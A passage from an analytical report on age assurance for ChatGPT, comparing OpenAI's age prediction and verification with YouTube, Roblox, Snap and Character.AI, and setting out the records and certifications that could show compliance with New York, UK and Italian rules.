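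Checking users' ages unless inference indicates with high confidence that they are adults suits laws that require companies to treat users of unknown age as minors. New York's rules on social media feeds require this, as does California's Adam's Law for companies that choose to determine ages. Ofcom expects the same of services that use inference. Rescorla and colleagues consider behavioural signals less suitable as the main check because these signals can't establish a user's age when they first use a service. That objection is much weaker if everyone starts with the teen protections, because the delay then inconveniences adults rather than leaving minors unprotected.

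Missing 3% of minors might still be too many for New York, which allows the software to miss only 1% of 13-year-olds. In the earlier breakdown by age, ten of the 100 minors are 13, so if one of the three missed minors is 13, the software misses 10% of that age group. The company would then have to make its software stricter for accounts that might belong to younger children, or stop using inference for users in New York.

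### What other services have chosen

YouTube is the closest large example of checking unless sure. It has been tightening its treatment of accounts without a verified age since 2025, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). In a reply to Ofcom, YouTube describes how this works in the UK:

1. The user enters a birth date when creating a Google account and can't go back to change it if the answer leads to restrictions.
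2. If the user claims to be an adult, software analyses activity linked to the Google account.
3. Protections for minors stay on until the software is confident that the user is over 18.
4. Anyone the software can't clear may prove their age with an ID, a credit card, a selfie or an email check.

YouTube's system has much the same parts as ChatGPT's, but YouTube restricts users whose age is in doubt, while ChatGPT seems to give new users with an adult birth date the adult version. YouTube also shows age-restricted videos only to signed-in users it has assessed as adults, so teenagers can't reach them by logging out.

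OpenAI would probably find this design harder to run than Google would. A Google account can hold years of activity from several products, which should make many adults easy to identify as adults. A new ChatGPT user has no such history, so OpenAI would have to ask a larger share of adults for proof of age.

YouTube calls its processes "highly effective", but its reply doesn't give error rates, detection times or the number of adults it fails to clear. Its design avoids the first-day problem, but outsiders can't tell whether the software is good enough to meet Ofcom's standard.

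Since January 2026, Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has required users worldwide to take a facial age check before they can chat, according to its reply to Ofcom. Like OpenAI, it uses Persona. About a month after the change, 45% of its 144 million daily users, or about 65 million people, had completed a face or ID check, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). A company can therefore run direct checks on a very large scale. The other users couldn't chat, though some may not have wanted to.

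Roblox uses the result to sort users into age bands, not just to separate adults from minors. Users aged 9 to 12, for example, can chat with people under 16, and those aged 13 to 15 can chat with people aged 9 to 17. If a scan misjudges a 12-year-old as 13, she can chat with 16- and 17-year-olds but not with adults. Adults can redo a mistaken check once, and parents can correct a child's age once.

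Roblox also uses inference after the check. If the scan places someone among younger children but they play like a teenager or an adult over time, Roblox may ask for another check. This can catch people who use someone else's account. OpenAI, by contrast, stops age prediction on verified accounts.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also prefers this order. Ofcom reports that the ICO now accepts inference to find children under 13 who have slipped past a robust age check, if the company can show its method is effective, necessary and proportionate. The ICO doesn't accept inference to make up for a weak check. Asking users to type in their birth date is a weak check, so OpenAI would struggle to use inference alone to enforce ChatGPT's minimum age of 13.

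Roblox told Ofcom that it was still assessing the effect of its checks. Moon (2026), in *Roblox vows to make changes*, reports that in August 2026 Australia's regulator found that adults could still contact children on the platform. Scanning tens of millions of faces had therefore not solved the problem the scans were meant to address. This doesn't prove that the scans were inaccurate, because an adult might use a child's account or a feature that the chat rules don't cover.

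In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that Snap had also agreed to introduce highly effective age checks for all its UK users over the summer.

Ofcom cites a report that people could trick the face scans used by Reddit and Discord with images of an adult video game character. Users share such tricks on social media, so the proportion of minors who pass a check can rise suddenly. A company that checks everyone would then have no other safeguard unless it also looked for signs that people who had passed were minors.

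Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, made a bigger change to what minors could do. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It planned to identify minors with its own age model and outside checks. Removing the feature makes both kinds of error more serious than they are on ChatGPT, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses the main product and a minor mistaken for an adult keeps a feature the company has decided minors shouldn't have.

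### OpenAI's exception in Italy

In some locations, OpenAI goes beyond appeals and requires users to verify their age to keep using ChatGPT because of legal requirements, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* In Italy, OpenAI deactivates the accounts of users who don't verify by the deadline. In January, PC Gamer's *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age* quoted a 60-day deadline, after which users would lose "certain features", so the penalty seems to have become harsher.

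Unlike the usual appeal, this required check can identify a minor whom the software has missed. But OpenAI doesn't say whether every user in Italy has to take it, and 60 days is a long time for a child to use the adult version.

The process for recovering deactivated accounts may also have a gap. Users can verify through Stripe, a payments company, and OpenAI says this restores access without changing the age status that determines whether they get ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI also mentions verification by a guardian. If the software had classified a 15-year-old as an adult, he could apparently recover his account with a parent's help and keep the adult version. To prevent this, OpenAI would also have to use the recovery check to choose the version.

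### The records a company should keep

A regulator or court would want measured figures in place of the invented ones in the comparison. A company that combines inference with a stronger check should keep these records:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Tests by year of age | Missed minors and wrongly restricted adults at each age, with inconclusive results shown separately |
| Time to detection | The share of minors identified after a day, a week, two weeks and a month, and the protections they had until then |
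| Results by group | Error rates by sex, ethnicity, disability and language, for both the software and the stronger check |
| Checks on suppliers | Test reports, the settings in use, and the date when someone last confirmed them |
| Complaints and appeals | How many people appealed, how many succeeded, why, and how long they waited |
| Certificates | The standard, the parts of the system the assessor examined, the software version and the expiry date |

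The tests should cover the service in normal use as well as in a laboratory. Most services in Ofcom's July study had dealt with some obvious ways to trick their checks, but fewer could show that they had systematically tested how the checks performed in real conditions. One large company builds test sets that statistically represent its users, and OpenAI could do the same.

A low number of detected mistakes isn't enough evidence that an age check works. Of the users who had completed a check, the four dating services in the study later identified fewer than four in 10,000 as under 18. But the share of 15- to 17-year-olds visiting the most popular dating apps was no lower in December 2025 than in May, before the new duties began. The survey samples were small, and a visit doesn't prove that a teenager passed the check. Still, the services may have found few minors because they weren't good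 at finding them, so a company should also record how it searched.

Ofcom also advises companies to track the share of users who pass as adults. That share averaged 57.8% across the study, excluding services that rely on inference, but varied greatly between types of service. There is no correct figure, because a pornography site and a games platform attract different people. A sudden rise on the same service would be more informative, since it could mean that a new way around the check is spreading or that someone has changed a setting.

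A company can weaken a good product by configuring it badly. Just under two thirds of the services that used face scans applied a challenge age, most often 21. Two pornography services used scans with no challenge age, and one of them described its supplier's software as a "no threshold model". Ofcom holds the service responsible in such cases, not the supplier. OpenAI should therefore be able to show which challenge age and liveness settings Persona uses for ChatGPT, as well as Persona's general test results.

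Records of appeals mainly show which adults were wrongly restricted. To find missed minors, ten services in the study let users report accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18. That wouldn't work well on ChatGPT, because users don't normally see each other's conversations. OpenAI could instead count the accounts in the adult version whose owners repeatedly say they are minors, and how many of those owners it then asks for proof of age. It could keep these totals without storing the conversations for longer.

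These records would also help a company decide which checks to offer. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no single method is sufficient because each has problems with accuracy or availability. They recommend letting users choose a more private method where possible. The services in Ofcom's study offered three methods on average. Extra attempts also help minors pass, so some services limit retries or withdraw a method after repeated failures. OpenAI limits unsuccessful attempts too, but doesn't say how many it allows.

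Cost is a weak reason for a company of OpenAI's size to offer only one method. Ofcom found that the reported costs of setting up an outside supplier's check were mostly in the tens of thousands of pounds, although its data were incomplete. Smaller companies may find this harder to afford.

### What certification proves

The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 provides a framework for age assurance. IEEE 2089.1, a technical standard published in 2024 by the engineering association IEEE, covers the design, assessment and use of online age verification systems.

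A certificate shows that an assessor found that a particular system met a standard's requirements. This is useful evidence, especially if the assessor tested the system instead of relying on the company's description. Certificates can also make suppliers easier to compare. Eight services in Ofcom's study said that their suppliers had passed independent tests or held certificates.

But a certificate doesn't prove that the system satisfies a particular law. The ISO framework doesn't limit how many minors a system can miss, so a system could in principle conform to it and still exceed New York's limits. Certification under New York's rules would be stronger evidence of compliance there, because the tester has to measure the system against those limits.

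The certificate also applies only to what the assessor examined. A certificate for Persona's face scan, for example, would not cover the accuracy of OpenAI's age prediction. Under checking on appeal, 12 of the 14 minors with adult access never take the scan. To cover them, an assessor would have to examine the whole process, including the rules about whom OpenAI asks for proof.

Roblox cites independent testing in which Persona's models misjudged the ages of under-18s by an average of 1.4 years. That average doesn't show how many minors pass an age check. To measure that, a company has to test the models at the setting it uses.

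Certificates go out of date when the software changes. OpenAI should repeat the tests whenever the version or threshold changes, even if the certificate hasn't expired.
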